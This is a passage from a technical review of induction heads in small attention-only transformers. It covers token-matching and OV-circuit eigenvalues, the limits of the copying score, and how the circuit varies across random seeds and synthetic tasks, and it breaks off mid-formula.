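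$$W_{\text{eff}} = W_E^\top \Big(I + \sum_h a_h W_{OV}^h\Big)^{\!\top} W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E ,$$

where $a_h$ is the attention that layer 0 head $h$ typically gives to the current token. This matrix has the same rank limit as $W$, but its diagonal could be cleaner. Chan and colleagues measured loss and not the matrix, so that part is still conjecture.

Several heads may also split the record of the previous token. In a different small language model, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found that most heads in one layer attend at least weakly to the previous token, and that their OV circuits mostly read from and write to different subspaces. The study treats this as weak evidence that the heads divide the work. If a previous-token head copies only part of an embedding, its own token-matching matrix will poorly distinguish tokens that differ mainly in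 the part it leaves out. Adding the matrices from several heads, as Olsson and colleagues did, would then give a more accurate picture, provided the induction head reads from all of those subspaces.

In the open model, the look-back-two head makes a precise diagonal less necessary. If the induction head confuses two tokens, the words before them can still identify the right position. The token-matching matrix could therefore understate how well the head performs on ordinary text, where similar tokens often appear in different contexts.

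Several induction heads might also compensate for one another's mistakes. If two heads confuse different tokens but both attend to the true match, their outputs add up at the correct token while their mistakes are spread over others. No one has tested this in a two-layer language model. Chan and colleagues always changed the inputs of heads 1.5 and 1.6 together, so their results can't show whether the two make different mistakes.

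The closest evidence comes from larger models. When Song and colleagues shuffled the QK matrices among a model's top induction heads, the probability of correct predictions fell only slightly, but it fell substantially when they replaced those matrices with QK matrices from other heads. The induction heads in those models therefore seem to match tokens in much the same way. If that also holds in two-layer models, the heads would tend to confuse the same tokens, and adding their outputs together would not cancel the mistakes.

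## Do the eigenvalues show copying, as claimed?

Once an induction head attends to the right token, it still has to raise that token's logit. Whether it does depends on its OV circuit,

$$M = W_U W_O W_V W_E ,$$

where column $j$ lists how attending to token $j$ changes every token's logit. Elhage and colleagues judged copying by the eigenvalues of this matrix. Strongly positive eigenvalues are good evidence that a head copies on average, but they don't show how many tokens it copies or how precisely.

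### Why a copying matrix has positive eigenvalues

An eigenvector of $M$ is a weighted mix of tokens $v$ that $M$ only rescales, so that $Mv = \lambda v$. Attending to that mix raises the logits of the same mix if the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is positive and lowers them if it is negative. A head that raised the logit of every attended token by $c$ and changed nothing else would have $M = cI$, and all its eigenvalues would equal $c$.

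A head with 64 dimensions has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues, too few for each of 50,000 tokens to have its own eigenvector. Elhage and colleagues suggest thinking of each eigenvector roughly as a group of tokens that raise one another's logits, such as plural words, or versions of a word that differ in capitalization or a leading space. Most eigenvectors have both positive and negative entries, which makes them more like two opposed groups. For example, attending to a plural word might raise the logits of plural words and lower those of singular words.

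The copying score condenses the eigenvalues into one number:

$$\text{copying score} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}.$$

The score is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their magnitudes, so eigenvalues of 3, 1 and −1 give 3/5, or 0.6. The score is +1 if all the nonzero eigenvalues are positive and −1 if they are all negative. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the numerator, while their full magnitudes count in the denominator. The pair $1 \pm i$, for example, adds 2 to the numerator and about 2.83 to the denominator, which pulls the score towards zero.

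A random matrix should have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. Elhage and colleagues saw roughly this in the OV circuits of untrained models. For an $n \times n$ matrix of independent, normally distributed entries, the score's standard deviation is about $1.5/n$, or 0.02 for a head with 64 dimensions. A score close to +1 is therefore very unlikely to result from random initial weights alone.

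### Reducing the matrix to the size of a head

Nobody needs to build the full matrix to find its eigenvalues. Let $A = W_U W_O$, which is 50,000 × 64, and $B = W_V W_E$, which is 64 × 50,000, so that $M = AB$. If $ABv = \lambda v$ for a nonzero $\lambda$, multiplying both sides by $B$ gives

$$BA\,(Bv) = \lambda\,(Bv).$$

The vector $Bv$ can't be zero, because $ABv$ would then be zero too. Every nonzero eigenvalue of $AB$ is therefore also an eigenvalue of $BA$, and the same argument works in the other direction. $BA$ is only 64 × 64, so at four bytes per entry it takes up 16 kilobytes, while $M$ would take up 10 gigabytes. The work of finding eigenvalues grows roughly with the cube of a matrix's width, so finding them for $BA$ takes almost 500 million times less computation. The zero eigenvalues that $BA$ leaves out would add nothing to either sum in the score.

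This reordering caused the error in the 2021 composition diagram, but it is valid here because it preserves eigenvalues. It is equally valid for the token-matching matrix.

The eigenvalues of $W_{OV}$ alone, without the embedding and unembedding, show whether a head preserves directions in the residual stream, which is different from whether it copies tokens. Suppose the embedding writes a token along the first axis of the stream and the unembedding reads it from the second. A head that only moves information from the first axis to the second copies the token perfectly, but all the eigenvalues of its $W_{OV}$ are zero. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same matrix.

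### The induction heads in the corner

In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed, every induction head had strongly positive eigenvalues in both its token-matching matrix and its OV circuit.

They argued that this result wasn't circular, because strong K-composition gives no reason to expect positive eigenvalues. For example, reversing the sign of an induction head's $W_{QK}$ doesn't change the norm of the product or the composition score, but it reverses the sign of every eigenvalue of the token-matching matrix, so that matrix's score goes from +1 to −1. The OV result is even less likely to be circular, because the K-composition score doesn't involve the induction head's OV circuit.

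The reply deals with circularity, but a positive OV score is also common among heads that have nothing to do with induction. In the one-layer model, ten of the twelve heads were copying heads. At that rate, three heads chosen at random would all be copying heads more than half the time. Olsson and colleagues likewise describe induction heads as a subset of the many copying heads in transformers. An induction head needs a copying OV circuit, so a negative score would have been a serious problem for the 2021 account. The token-matching eigenvalues are more useful than a positive OV score for distinguishing induction heads from the other heads in the model, since a positive score does little to separate them.

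### Does the score agree with what heads do?

In small attention-only models, the copying score correlates well with the behavioural measure that Olsson and colleagues used, though they give no coefficient in the text. That measure is the attended token's share of the increase in logits across 25 random tokens. They also found that heads with a positive prefix-matching score were more likely to have a positive behavioural copying score, especially where prefix matching was strongest.

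The agreement is useful because the two measures can fail in different ways. The eigenvalues cover the whole vocabulary, including tokens that rarely occur, but they don't show how the head behaves on an actual input. The behavioural test uses real activations but covers only a few tokens.

Both measures run from −1 to +1, but a score of 0 means something different on each. If a head raises all 25 tokens equally, the attended token gets only about a twenty-fifth of the increase. This rescales to a behavioural score close to −1, while the head's eigenvalue copying score could be close to 0. A very low behavioural score can therefore mean either that a head suppresses tokens or that it has no preference among them, and only the eigenvalues distinguish these cases.

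Olsson and colleagues also forgot to put a start marker before the random tokens in the behavioural test, and as a result some heads that did prefix matching on real text got abnormally low scores. An induction head normally attends to that marker when it finds no match, so leaving it out would force the head to attend elsewhere. This mistake may explain some of the scatter between the two measures.

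Neither measure follows a head's output through later layers. One head in a 40-layer model helped with translation and had a prefix-matching score of 0.85, but its behavioural copying score was only 0.20. Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers process its output further. This limitation matters a good deal for layer 0 heads, but less for induction heads in small attention-only models, which form in the last layer and so write directly to the logits.

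### Where the score goes wrong

Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and the OV circuit

$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 4 \\ -2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 3, so its copying score is +1. But its first column shows that attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1.

This happens because the eigenvectors are far from perpendicular. They are $(2,1)$ for the eigenvalue 1 and $(1,1)$ for the eigenvalue 3, only about 18 degrees apart. The first token, $(1,0)$, is the first eigenvector minus the second. The matrix leaves the first eigenvector unchanged and triples the second, which gives $(2,1) - 3\,(1,1) = (-1,-2)$. The first entry of this result, $-1$, is the token's diagonal entry. If the eigenvectors were perpendicular, positive eigenvalues could not produce a negative diagonal entry. Because such matrices are possible, Elhage and colleagues treated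 positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying but not as proof.

The example is milder than it looks, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. Attending to the first token lowers the second token's logit by 2, so the first token still gains on the second. In a larger vocabulary, it would lose ground to every token whose logit the head left unchanged. Transposing the matrix produces a plainer failure:

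$$M_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues and the score are unchanged, but attending to the first token now lowers its logit by 1 and raises the other token's by 4.

The score can also be too low. Take

$$M_3 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are 1 and −3 and whose score is −0.5. Adding 2 to every entry turns it into the identity matrix, and adding the same amount to all the logits doesn't change any probability. A head with this OV circuit therefore copies both tokens exactly as well as a head with the identity matrix, which scores +1. Subtracting each column's mean before computing the eigenvalues removes the discrepancy. The behavioural measure already subtracts the mean.

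A single strong direction can also dominate the score. If one eigenvalue is 60 and the other 63 are each −0.1, the score is 53.7/66.3, or 0.81. If that direction separates singular words from plural ones, the head would copy grammatical number and little else. In models slightly larger than those in the 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. They thought this was copying in a meaningful sense, but it isn't what an induction head needs to repeat a random token.

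### Counting the tokens that a head copies

The obvious alternative is to look at the diagonal of $M$, where each entry is a token's effect on its own logit. The diagonal entries add up to the sum of the eigenvalues, so their average gives the same information as the score's numerator. The share of positive entries is more informative, because it would reveal a head that copies a few tokens strongly and suppresses the rest.

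A stricter test is to count how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. Elhage and colleagues considered both alternatives to the eigenvalue score and wrote that these also suggested copying in their one-layer heads, whose matrices had mostly positive diagonal entries. They kept the eigenvalue score as a working definition because it agreed with these checks and with their own reading of the matrices, but they didn't think any of the measures was fully robust.

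When each head copies only some features of a token, the copying score can be +1 even though no single head makes the token its sole top output. Suppose the vocabulary is "cat", "cats", "Cat" and "Cats". One head copies only number, so attending to "cats" adds 1 to the logits of "cats" and "Cats" and subtracts 1 from the other two. A second head copies only capitalisation, so attending to "cats" adds 1 to "cats" and "cat" and subtracts 1 from the other two. Both heads have a copying score of +1, but neither alone raises "cats" above every other token. If both attend to "cats", their effects add up to 2 for "cats", 0 for "cat" and "Cats", and −2 for "Cat". The same pattern holds for the other tokens, so each is now its own top output. The copying score of the combined heads is still +1, so it doesn't reflect the improvement.

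In 2023 the GitHub user Mihonarium published code that plots the sum of the OV circuits of heads 1.4 and 1.10 in a two-layer model. The sum should have rank 128, rather than the 64 of a single head. The code also trains an artificial OV circuit of rank 64, using the model's own embedding and unembedding, to make as many tokens as possible their own top output. It then counts how many tokens rank first in their own output and how many rank in the top five, which gives an estimate of the best a single head could do. Without that estimate, it would be hard to know whether a head that puts 30% of tokens first is a poor copier or close to its limit. The published code doesn't include its output, so it gives no figures.

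*Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, shows how informative such counts can be. That head does the opposite of copying. The study found that when the head attended to a token, that token was among the ten whose logits fell most for 84.7% of the vocabulary, and in the bottom 5% for 98.9%. By chance, only about one token in 5,000 would be in the bottom ten. In ordinary text where the head attended strongly to some token, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.2% of cases. A copying score of −1 would have shown only the direction of the effect.

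None of the studies of open two-layer language models discussed so far lists copying scores for each head, or the share of tokens that each induction head ranks first. Scherlis reported that Redwood's induction head copies, but gave no numbers. The closest figure is the one token in five from *Induction in Both Directions*, which studied masked diffusion models. The claim that induction heads copy therefore has support from a second group's language models, but the numerical evidence for it still comes mainly from Anthropic's models.

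### Smeared keys and blocks of six letters

One small replication computed the scores and found many heads close to −1. A hobbyist trained three tiny attention-only models on 24-letter sequences, each a block of six random letters, such as ABCDEF, repeated four times. An induction circuit should predict most of the letters after the first six.

One of the models had two layers, one had a single layer, and one had a single layer with "smeared keys", Olsson and colleagues' term for blending each position's key with the key before it. This change lets a single layer find B in x A B y A. A head that gives all the weight to the previous key in effect has a perfect previous-token head built in.

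All three models had four heads per layer, a width of 32, and between 5,000 and 10,000 parameters. They had no biases or layer normalisation, and they added sinusoidal position signals only to the queries and keys, much as the 2021 models did. Each of the 10,000 training steps used 256 sequences.

In every model the direct path from embedding to unembedding had a copying score very close to −1, so the current letter lowered its own chance of coming next. Two of the four heads in the smeared-key model also scored fairly close to −1 and suppressed the last few letters. The hobbyist called them "anti-induction heads" and reported that all the heads in "layer 1" of the two-layer model had a similar effect.

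The write-up numbers layers from one, so the suppressing heads in that last result are in what others in this field call layer 0. Induction heads would be in the second layer. According to the hobbyist's tentative account, the second layer does copy. Its heads use K-composition with one of the first-layer heads to find the first occurrence of the next letter. They also use V-composition to copy what the first layer wrote at the last three or so positions, which extends the suppression to the last four to six letters. The 2021 paper had found V-composition unimportant in its model.

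The replication doesn't contradict the claim that induction heads copy. It shows that a head's direct effect on the logits can differ from its role in a circuit. A previous-token head may directly lower the previous letter's logit while giving the induction head usable information about that letter, because the induction head's QK circuit can reverse the sign.

The hobbyist attributes the suppression to the models having four heads for only six possible letters. Guessing among six equally likely letters gives a loss of 1.79, and ruling out three of them reduces it to 1.10. When all six letters differ, which happens in about 54% of random blocks, the next letter is always the one that hasn't appeared in the last five places, so a model could find it by elimination alone. A language model has far more candidates and would gain much less from elimination, since ruling out three of 2,000 would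 reduce the loss by only about 0.0015.

| Test | One layer, smeared keys: loss | Two layers: loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sequences | 1.24 | 1.40 |
| Sequences of doubled letters, such as AABBCC | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Two different blocks, then the first one twice | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Two different blocks, then the second one twice | 0.73 | 6.42 |

The direct path's weights make an immediate repeat unlikely, so doubled letters were expected to raise the loss. The loss rose by 86% in the smeared-key model and 65% in the two-layer model. This is a successful prediction from the eigenvalues, but the suppression of repeats may not account for all of the increase. In repeated copies of AABBCC, each letter is followed once by itself and once by a different letter, so a head that matches only the current letter would also predict the next one poorly.

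The last two rows, which count only the final 12 letters, are more revealing. After XYZRSTABCDEF, a token-matching induction head should predict either continuation well after its first letter, because each letter appeared earlier, followed by the correct next letter. But the two-layer model had a loss of 6.42 when ABCDEF came next, much worse than the 3.26 from guessing evenly among 26 letters. It had apparently learned to give recent letters such low probability that it couldn't repeat a block it had just read.

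The smeared-key model did reasonably well on both continuations, but it may not have done so by matching letters. Its two copying heads attend to the letter five places back, which is always the right one when every block has six letters. A head can do that from position alone, without smeared keys. Varying the block length would have removed this shortcut and made the comparison a much better test of induction.

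Having few candidates can't be the only reason small models learn to suppress. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) found negative scores for heads throughout the second layer of a model that continues numerical sequences, a task with no short list of tokens to eliminate. Those heads attend to vectors similar to the current one and write the negatives of those vectors.

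A strongly negative OV score doesn't always mean that a head is suppressing a prediction. Elhage and colleagues found heads with large negative eigenvalues in $W_{OV}$ that attend mainly to the current token, and suggested that these heads may be erasing information from the residual stream to make room for other information.

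## What changes when only the random seed changes?

The random seed sets a model's initial weights and often the order of its training examples, so two runs with the same architecture and dataset can end with different weights. The seed can change which heads become previous-token heads and induction heads, how many of each there are, when they form and how strong they become.

Most of these differences are compatible with the 2021 account. Swapping all the weights of two heads in the same layer leaves the model's output unchanged, so it doesn't matter whether induction ends up in head 1.0 or head 1.6. The account also describes a trained model rather than the course of its training, so differences in timing don't contradict it. The number of heads matters more, because a second layer 0 head that feeds the induction head contradicts the claim that only one connection is significant. The mechanism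 itself would be in doubt if some seeds produced induction without a previous-token head, or with a layer 1 head that attended to the wrong token and still helped to produce the right answer.

### A model that matches images to labels

The closest look at how the circuit varies comes from a synthetic task. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer, a width of 64 and rotary position embeddings. Each input has five items: an image, its label, a second image, its label, and then one of the two images again. Given A 0 B 1 A, the model should answer 0. (The paper counts layers from one, so its "Layer 2 Head 3" is head 1.3 in the usual numbering.)

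The images are handwritten characters from Omniglot, and a fixed, pretrained image network converts them into vectors. The main experiments used 50 characters and five labels, giving 78,400 different training sequences. The labels change at random from one sequence to the next, so the model can't memorise which label belongs to which character. It has to look the answer up in the context, and only that final answer counts toward the loss.

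Early in training, the model learned to choose between the two labels in its context, which gave 50% accuracy and a loss of about 0.69. Accuracy stayed there for a long time, then rose abruptly to 99.99%. The model generalised well to 100 characters it had never seen and to held-out pairs of labels.

Induction heads appeared at the same time as the improvement. Singh and colleagues measured each head's induction strength as its attention to the correct label minus its attention to the incorrect one. All eight heads in layer 1 developed some induction behaviour, and head 1.3 developed it first and most strongly.

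### Why one induction head isn't the end of it

Removing head 1.3 lowered accuracy only to about 98%, and removing any other single head had almost no effect. Because this test alone could make most of the induction heads seem to do nothing, Singh and colleagues also did the reverse and removed every layer 1 head except one. Head 1.3 reached about 98% accuracy by itself, roughly matching the other seven heads together. Several weaker heads also did well alone, and heads with greater induction strength generally did better.

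The heads' contributions add up. When the researchers restored the heads one by one, from strongest to weakest, the loss fell at each step. This makes sense because training minimises the loss, which keeps falling after the answers are right. If one head puts the correct label's logit 3 above the other label's, the loss is about 0.049. A second head that adds another 3 cuts the loss to about 0.0025 without changing the model's top answer.

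However, the task doesn't require several heads. In further runs from the same initial weights, the researchers kept only one layer 1 head active throughout training. Every such model reached near-perfect training accuracy, but later than the full model. Extra heads evidently speed up learning, so the number that learn induction may reflect the model's spare capacity. In a language model, where the same heads could also learn word patterns, we might expect fewer of them to learn induction.

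Head 1.3 also learned fastest when trained alone, which suggests that the strongest head is the one with the most favourable initial weights. The pattern did not hold beyond that head. Head 1.1 was the second to emerge in the full model and the second strongest, but the third slowest when trained alone. Its progress in the full model may have depended on head 1.3 already being there.

### Several previous-token heads, and a second kind of connection

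Layer 0 had three previous-token heads (0.1, 0.2 and 0.5). To find out what these heads supplied to layer 1, Singh and colleagues removed layer 0 heads while keeping either layer 1's attention patterns or its values unchanged. Any damage had to come through the values, and therefore copying, when the attention patterns were kept, and through attention, and therefore matching, when the values were kept.

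| Layer 0 heads removed | Accuracy with layer 1 attention preserved | Accuracy with layer 1 values preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |
| All eight | 55% | 11% |

The previous-token heads matter for matching, as the 2021 account requires. But the other five heads matter a great deal for copying through V-composition, which Elhage and colleagues had found little of in their model. The last row is odd because, with attention preserved, removing all eight heads does less harm than removing five. Singh and colleagues suggest that the previous-token heads can interfere with copying. A previous-token head writes the image's identity at the label's position, where the induction head may pick it up along with the label.

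The researchers then left a single head active in each layer for matching. Heads 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 each exceeded 50% accuracy when paired with head 0.2. Heads 1.1 and 1.3 also did so with head 0.5, as did head 1.3 with head 0.1. The best pair, 0.2 and 1.3, reached 90%. Heads 1.1 and 1.3 can therefore each use more than one previous-token head, and heads 0.2 and 0.5 can each serve more than one induction head. Composition scores identified the strongest of these connections but were much noisier overall, as they were on the open language model.

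### Fixing part of the circuit during training

Ablating a trained model can show which parts matter, but not which part delayed learning. Singh and colleagues studied the delay by clamping some of the model's activations, or forcing them to ideal values, from the first training step while the rest of the model learned as usual.

They illustrate the idea with three unknown vectors that a model must learn through their product:

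$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a_i^{*}b_j^{*}c_k^{*} - a_i b_j c_k\right)^2 .$$

The starred vectors are the targets. Suppose each vector is a single number with a target of 1 and a starting value of 0.1. The pull on $a$ is $(1 - abc)\,bc$, which starts at about 0.01, so $a$ hardly moves at first. As the three numbers grow, each strengthens the pull on the others, and the loss drops suddenly after a long plateau. Clamping $b$ and $c$ at 1 raises the initial pull on $a$ to 0.9, about 90 times as strong, and the loss falls smoothly with no plateau. A plateau that remains after clamping therefore suggests that at least two of the unclamped parts still depend on each other.

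They applied this to a model whose only active layer 1 head was 1.3:

| Part forced to be perfect | How the model learned the rest |
|---|---|
| None | Long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| One layer 0 head's attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| All of layer 0's part in matching | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| The induction head's copying | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
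| The whole matching process | Smooth decline |
| Layer 0's part in matching, and copying | Close to a smooth decline |

From this they identified three sub-circuits. In one, a layer 0 head attends to the previous token and copies it forward. In another, the induction head matches its query to the resulting key. The third copies the label to the output. A perfect previous-token attention pattern made little difference by itself, so the layer 0 head must also write what it copies in a form that the induction head can use.

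With more characters in the data, the model took longer to learn the matching sub-circuit but not the copying one, while more labels delayed only copying. Most earlier work had treated copying as the easy part. If a model learns the two separately, a training run could in principle produce a head that does one well and the other badly.

In one preliminary experiment, Singh and colleagues trained models from three different initialisations, and all three developed induction circuits with several previous-token heads. They then started a new model from the first initialisation and gave it the trained first layer of one of the three models. The second layer learned much faster when that first layer came from the same initialisation. All three trained first layers do the same job, but they write their results in different directions of the residual stream, and the second layer's initial weights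 suit some directions better than others. We should therefore expect what the heads do to vary less across seeds than the individual weights do.

### Where individual heads go wrong

By itself, head 1.3 gave the wrong answer on 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences. With a perfect attention pattern in place of its own, it made only 58 errors, so nearly all of its mistakes came from matching. Weaker heads were also poor at copying. Even with perfect attention, head 1.7 reached only about 71% accuracy.

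Singh and colleagues considered whether later heads form to correct the mistakes of earlier ones, and found mixed evidence. The other heads tended to do worse than usual on the sequences that head 1.3 got wrong, so those sequences seem to have been hard for every head. Head 1.5, for example, was right on 56% of them, compared with 65% overall. The copying errors varied more between heads. Head 1.3 made relatively more of them on two of the five labels, where heads 1.1 and 1.5 made almost none.

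Adding heads together would therefore correct copying errors more than matching errors in this model. There is some reason to expect the same in larger language models, whose induction heads appear to match tokens in similar ways. But the evidence about copying comes from only 58 sequences, and the researchers left the question open.

### Five seeds of the image-label model

Singh and colleagues repeated their work with five initialisations. Changing only the order of the training data made little or no difference, so the variation they report comes from the initial weights.

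The sub-circuit findings held across all five models. So did the link between a head's induction strength and how well it performs alone, which the paper plots for all 40 layer 1 heads. Heads that learned faster alone also tended to become stronger in the full model, but this link was weaker and had more exceptions. The initial weights therefore influence which head comes to dominate but don't determine it. The paper gives no correlation coefficients. Heads from the same model also aren't independent, so the 40 points are weaker evidence than 40 separate training runs would be.

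The effect of the data varied more between seeds. Adding labels usually delayed learning, but with some seeds a model with 15 labels learned as quickly as one with 10.

The closest thing to a counterexample appeared in a simpler version of the task with only two labels in total. Singh and colleagues sometimes saw models solve it by copying both labels from the context and then using a head to subtract the wrong one. This head fails both parts of the behavioural definition, since it attends to the wrong token and lowers that token's logit. They didn't see this with more labels, and they suspect that a half-formed version of the circuit is too unreliable for training to build on. A language model has thousands of possible next tokens, so this alternative is presumably even less likely there.

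### Four seeds of a language model

The evidence on ordinary text comes mainly from one design. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, a width of 256, a context of 1,024 tokens and a vocabulary of 5,000. They saved it at many points over 50,000 training steps and divided training into stages using the local learning coefficient, which roughly measures how much the loss rises when the weights shift slightly.

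In the first 900 steps, the model learned which tokens tend to follow which. By step 6,500 it had learned common longer phrases. Two heads in layer 0 then began to attend strongly to the previous token, and between steps 8,500 and 17,000 two heads in layer 1 became induction heads. The connection between the layers started to form before the behaviour did. According to *Embryology of a Language Model*, K-composition between these heads rose gradually from around step 2,000, while most of the change in their prefix-matching scores came after step 8,500.

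Hoogland and colleagues compared the loss and learning coefficient curves of runs with five different seeds. All five runs went through the same first four stages, and three had further subdivisions late in training. These curves describe the model as a whole, so they don't show which heads did what.

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) trained three more models in the same way and classified the heads in each.

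| Seed | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0.1, 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.6, 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.0, 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.1, 1.3 |

Both roles appear in every run, which supports the first claim of the 2021 paper. Two of the four runs have exactly one head of each kind, much like Redwood's "often one of each". With only four runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of such runs is about 7% to 93%.

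The two runs with two previous-token heads are also the two with two induction heads. This is only weak evidence that the heads form in pairs, because among four runs that overlap would occur by chance one time in six, and heads don't pair off in the image-label model. The counts may also depend on how strictly the researchers labeled heads. Wang and colleagues mention "one of the previous-token heads" in seed 2, although they label only one.

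Every run has exactly one current-token head, which attends mainly to the token at its own position. This is the most consistent departure from the minimal circuit. The 2021 account doesn't require such a head, but Redwood's causal scrubbing study found that part of the induction heads' queries comes from layer 0 heads that rewrite the current token. If the current-token heads here also contribute to those queries, even the runs with one previous-token head and one induction head don't have the minimal wiring. Wang and colleagues didn't test that connection in each run.

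One of the scores used to label the heads in seed 1 has a problem. Hoogland and colleagues describe their prefix-matching score as attention from the second A to the first A, but an induction head should attend to the B after the first A. Implemented literally, their test would find heads that attend to copies of the current token. The labels don't rest on this score alone, because Wang and colleagues also checked the heads on real text. They removed each head, found the tokens whose predictions worsened most, and looked at where the head had been attending. Heads 1.6 and 1.7 passed this test, which requires attention to B.

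### How alike are two induction heads in the same model?

The induction heads in the image-label model are largely interchangeable, but the two in the original language model are less so. Wang and colleagues found that head 1.7 formed several thousand steps before head 1.6, and that 1.6 was more involved in repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, which are common in code. The weights of 1.6 mattered more than those of 1.7 for predicting code, although the two mattered almost equally on the general training text. The previous-token heads showed a similar division, with 0.1 mattering most for proper nouns and 0.4 for dates and runs of spaces.

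Heads have more opportunity to specialise on text than on a task with 50 images and five labels, so both results could be typical of their settings. However, the detailed evidence of specialisation comes from a single run, so it's unclear whether heads 1.1 and 1.3 in seed 4 specialise in the same way, or how the lone induction heads in seeds 2 and 3 handle patterns from code.

### Grouping the heads without looking at attention

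Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, used a different method to study the same four models. For each head, they made small random changes to its weights and measured whether the changes that raised the overall loss also made a particular token harder to predict. If so, the head probably helps to predict that token. This gave every token a list of values, one per head, and they looked for the main patterns of variation across those lists.

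The strongest pattern was common to all the heads. The second separated the previous-token, current-token and induction heads from the rest in all four seeds. This supports the classification without using attention patterns. It also groups the current-token head with the induction circuit, although the 2021 account does not include that head in the circuit. But the second pattern accounted for only 1.83% of the variation in layer 0 and 0.39% in layer 1 of the original model. It also shows only that these heads matter for similar tokens, which could be true even if they don't read from one another.

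*Embryology of a Language Model* analysed both layers together and again found that the models organise their predictions similarly overall, although the heads responsible differ between models. Its three additional models appear to be the ones that Wang and colleagues had already trained, so it probably adds no new runs.

None of these runs can show whether the seed also determines if a model uses K-composition or copies positions. The language models use the shortformer scheme and the image-label model uses rotary embeddings, both of which keep position vectors out of the residual stream, so there are none for a head to copy.

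### What the seed studies have measured

Across seeds, these studies have mostly measured behaviour (the loss, where the heads attend, and how well the model does without them) and have seldom repeated the analysis of the weights. Hoogland and colleagues give K-composition scores for their main run, and Singh and colleagues give composition scores for one model. None of the five papers lists the eigenvalues of the token-matching matrix and the OV circuit for each seed, although those eigenvalues were the 2021 paper's main evidence for matching and copying.

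The four language models are well suited to that analysis because researchers could compare the runs with one induction head to those with two.

Estimating how often each arrangement occurs would take many more runs, and these are easiest to do with small synthetic models. Singh and colleagues trained theirs in about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, so a hundred seeds would take about twelve hours.

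## Does the same circuit form on synthetic tasks?

Two-layer transformers learn the induction circuit on artificial data if the task rewards them for finding an earlier match and copying what followed it. Researchers have shown this with labelled items, random vectors and random walks between ten states. But only the model trained on labelled items was attention-only, and the transformer trained on random walks learned a different solution when its training data had too little variety.

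Synthetic data make the circuit easier to study. The researcher knows the right answer to every example, and a model with one head per layer can solve the task, so no other head in the layer can share or obscure the computation. Training runs are also short. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) reports that a typical run of 1,000 steps takes about a minute on one consumer graphics card.

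The drawback of synthetic tasks is that the task can determine the result, either by leaving the model nothing else to learn or by permitting a shortcut. Gonon and colleagues describe two shortcuts. If the tokens to match come from a small fixed set, a model can memorise them and run the circuit only for those tokens. If the matching token differs on average from the others, a model can pick it out without comparing it with anything. The letter-block models with suppressing heads could use a third shortcut, attending a fixed distance back.

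### One head in each layer

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Tiberiu Muşat and colleagues at ETH Zurich trained an attention-only model with one head in each of its two layers. Each sequence has eight item-label pairs followed by a repeat of one item, whose label the model must give. The 16 tokens in the pairs are all different and come from a vocabulary of 32. The pairings change with each sequence, so memorising them is useless. Training took only 300 steps of 512 sequences each.

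The sequence starts at a random position, so the same position can hold an item in one sequence and a label in another. The model therefore can't learn which positions hold labels.

The residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, far more than this task needs, so each embedding, and each copy of one that a head writes, can have a direction almost to itself. This let the researchers rewrite the weights as tables indexed by tokens and positions, each with one dominant line. In layer 0, the table compares positions, and the line runs just off the diagonal, so each position attends to the one before. In layer 1, the table compares the current token with the token that the first head copied, and the line is the diagonal. The line is also the diagonal in the table for the output weights, so the model predicts the token that the second head retrieved.

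The layer 1 table is the token-matching matrix, and its diagonal stands out across the whole vocabulary, which no study of two-layer language models has shown. But the heads here have 2,048 dimensions for only 32 tokens, so they avoid the rank limit that causes interference in language models. Training evidently finds a nearly clean diagonal when the heads have enough dimensions. The table also confirms that the second head matches tokens rather than positions.

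### How training reaches the circuit

Muşat and colleagues analysed a simpler model to explain how gradient descent arrives at these weights. The model has no value matrices, and it stores each head's output in a separate part of the stream instead of adding it to the rest. Items, labels and positions are random vectors of $D$ numbers, and the model has $28D^2$ weights. They proved that the weights can move in only 19 directions, however large $D$ is, if all the weights start at zero and each step uses the average gradient over all possible data.

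The proof uses symmetry. Rotating all the items together produces data that are just as likely as the original data, so the average gradient can't be biased toward any one direction. This restricts each block of the weights to a combination of one or two fixed matrices, such as the identity.

In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers grew large. $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item before it, $\beta$ makes the query attend to the label whose item it matches, and $\gamma$ makes the model output that label. When the researchers held the other 16 at zero, the loss followed almost the same curve and fell slightly sooner, so the circuit can form without them.

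With three numbers left, two formulas describe the attention. Suppose there are $N$ pairs and the query asks about the last one. The correct label attends to its own item with weight

$$w = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha} + 2N - 2},$$

and the query attends to the correct label with weight

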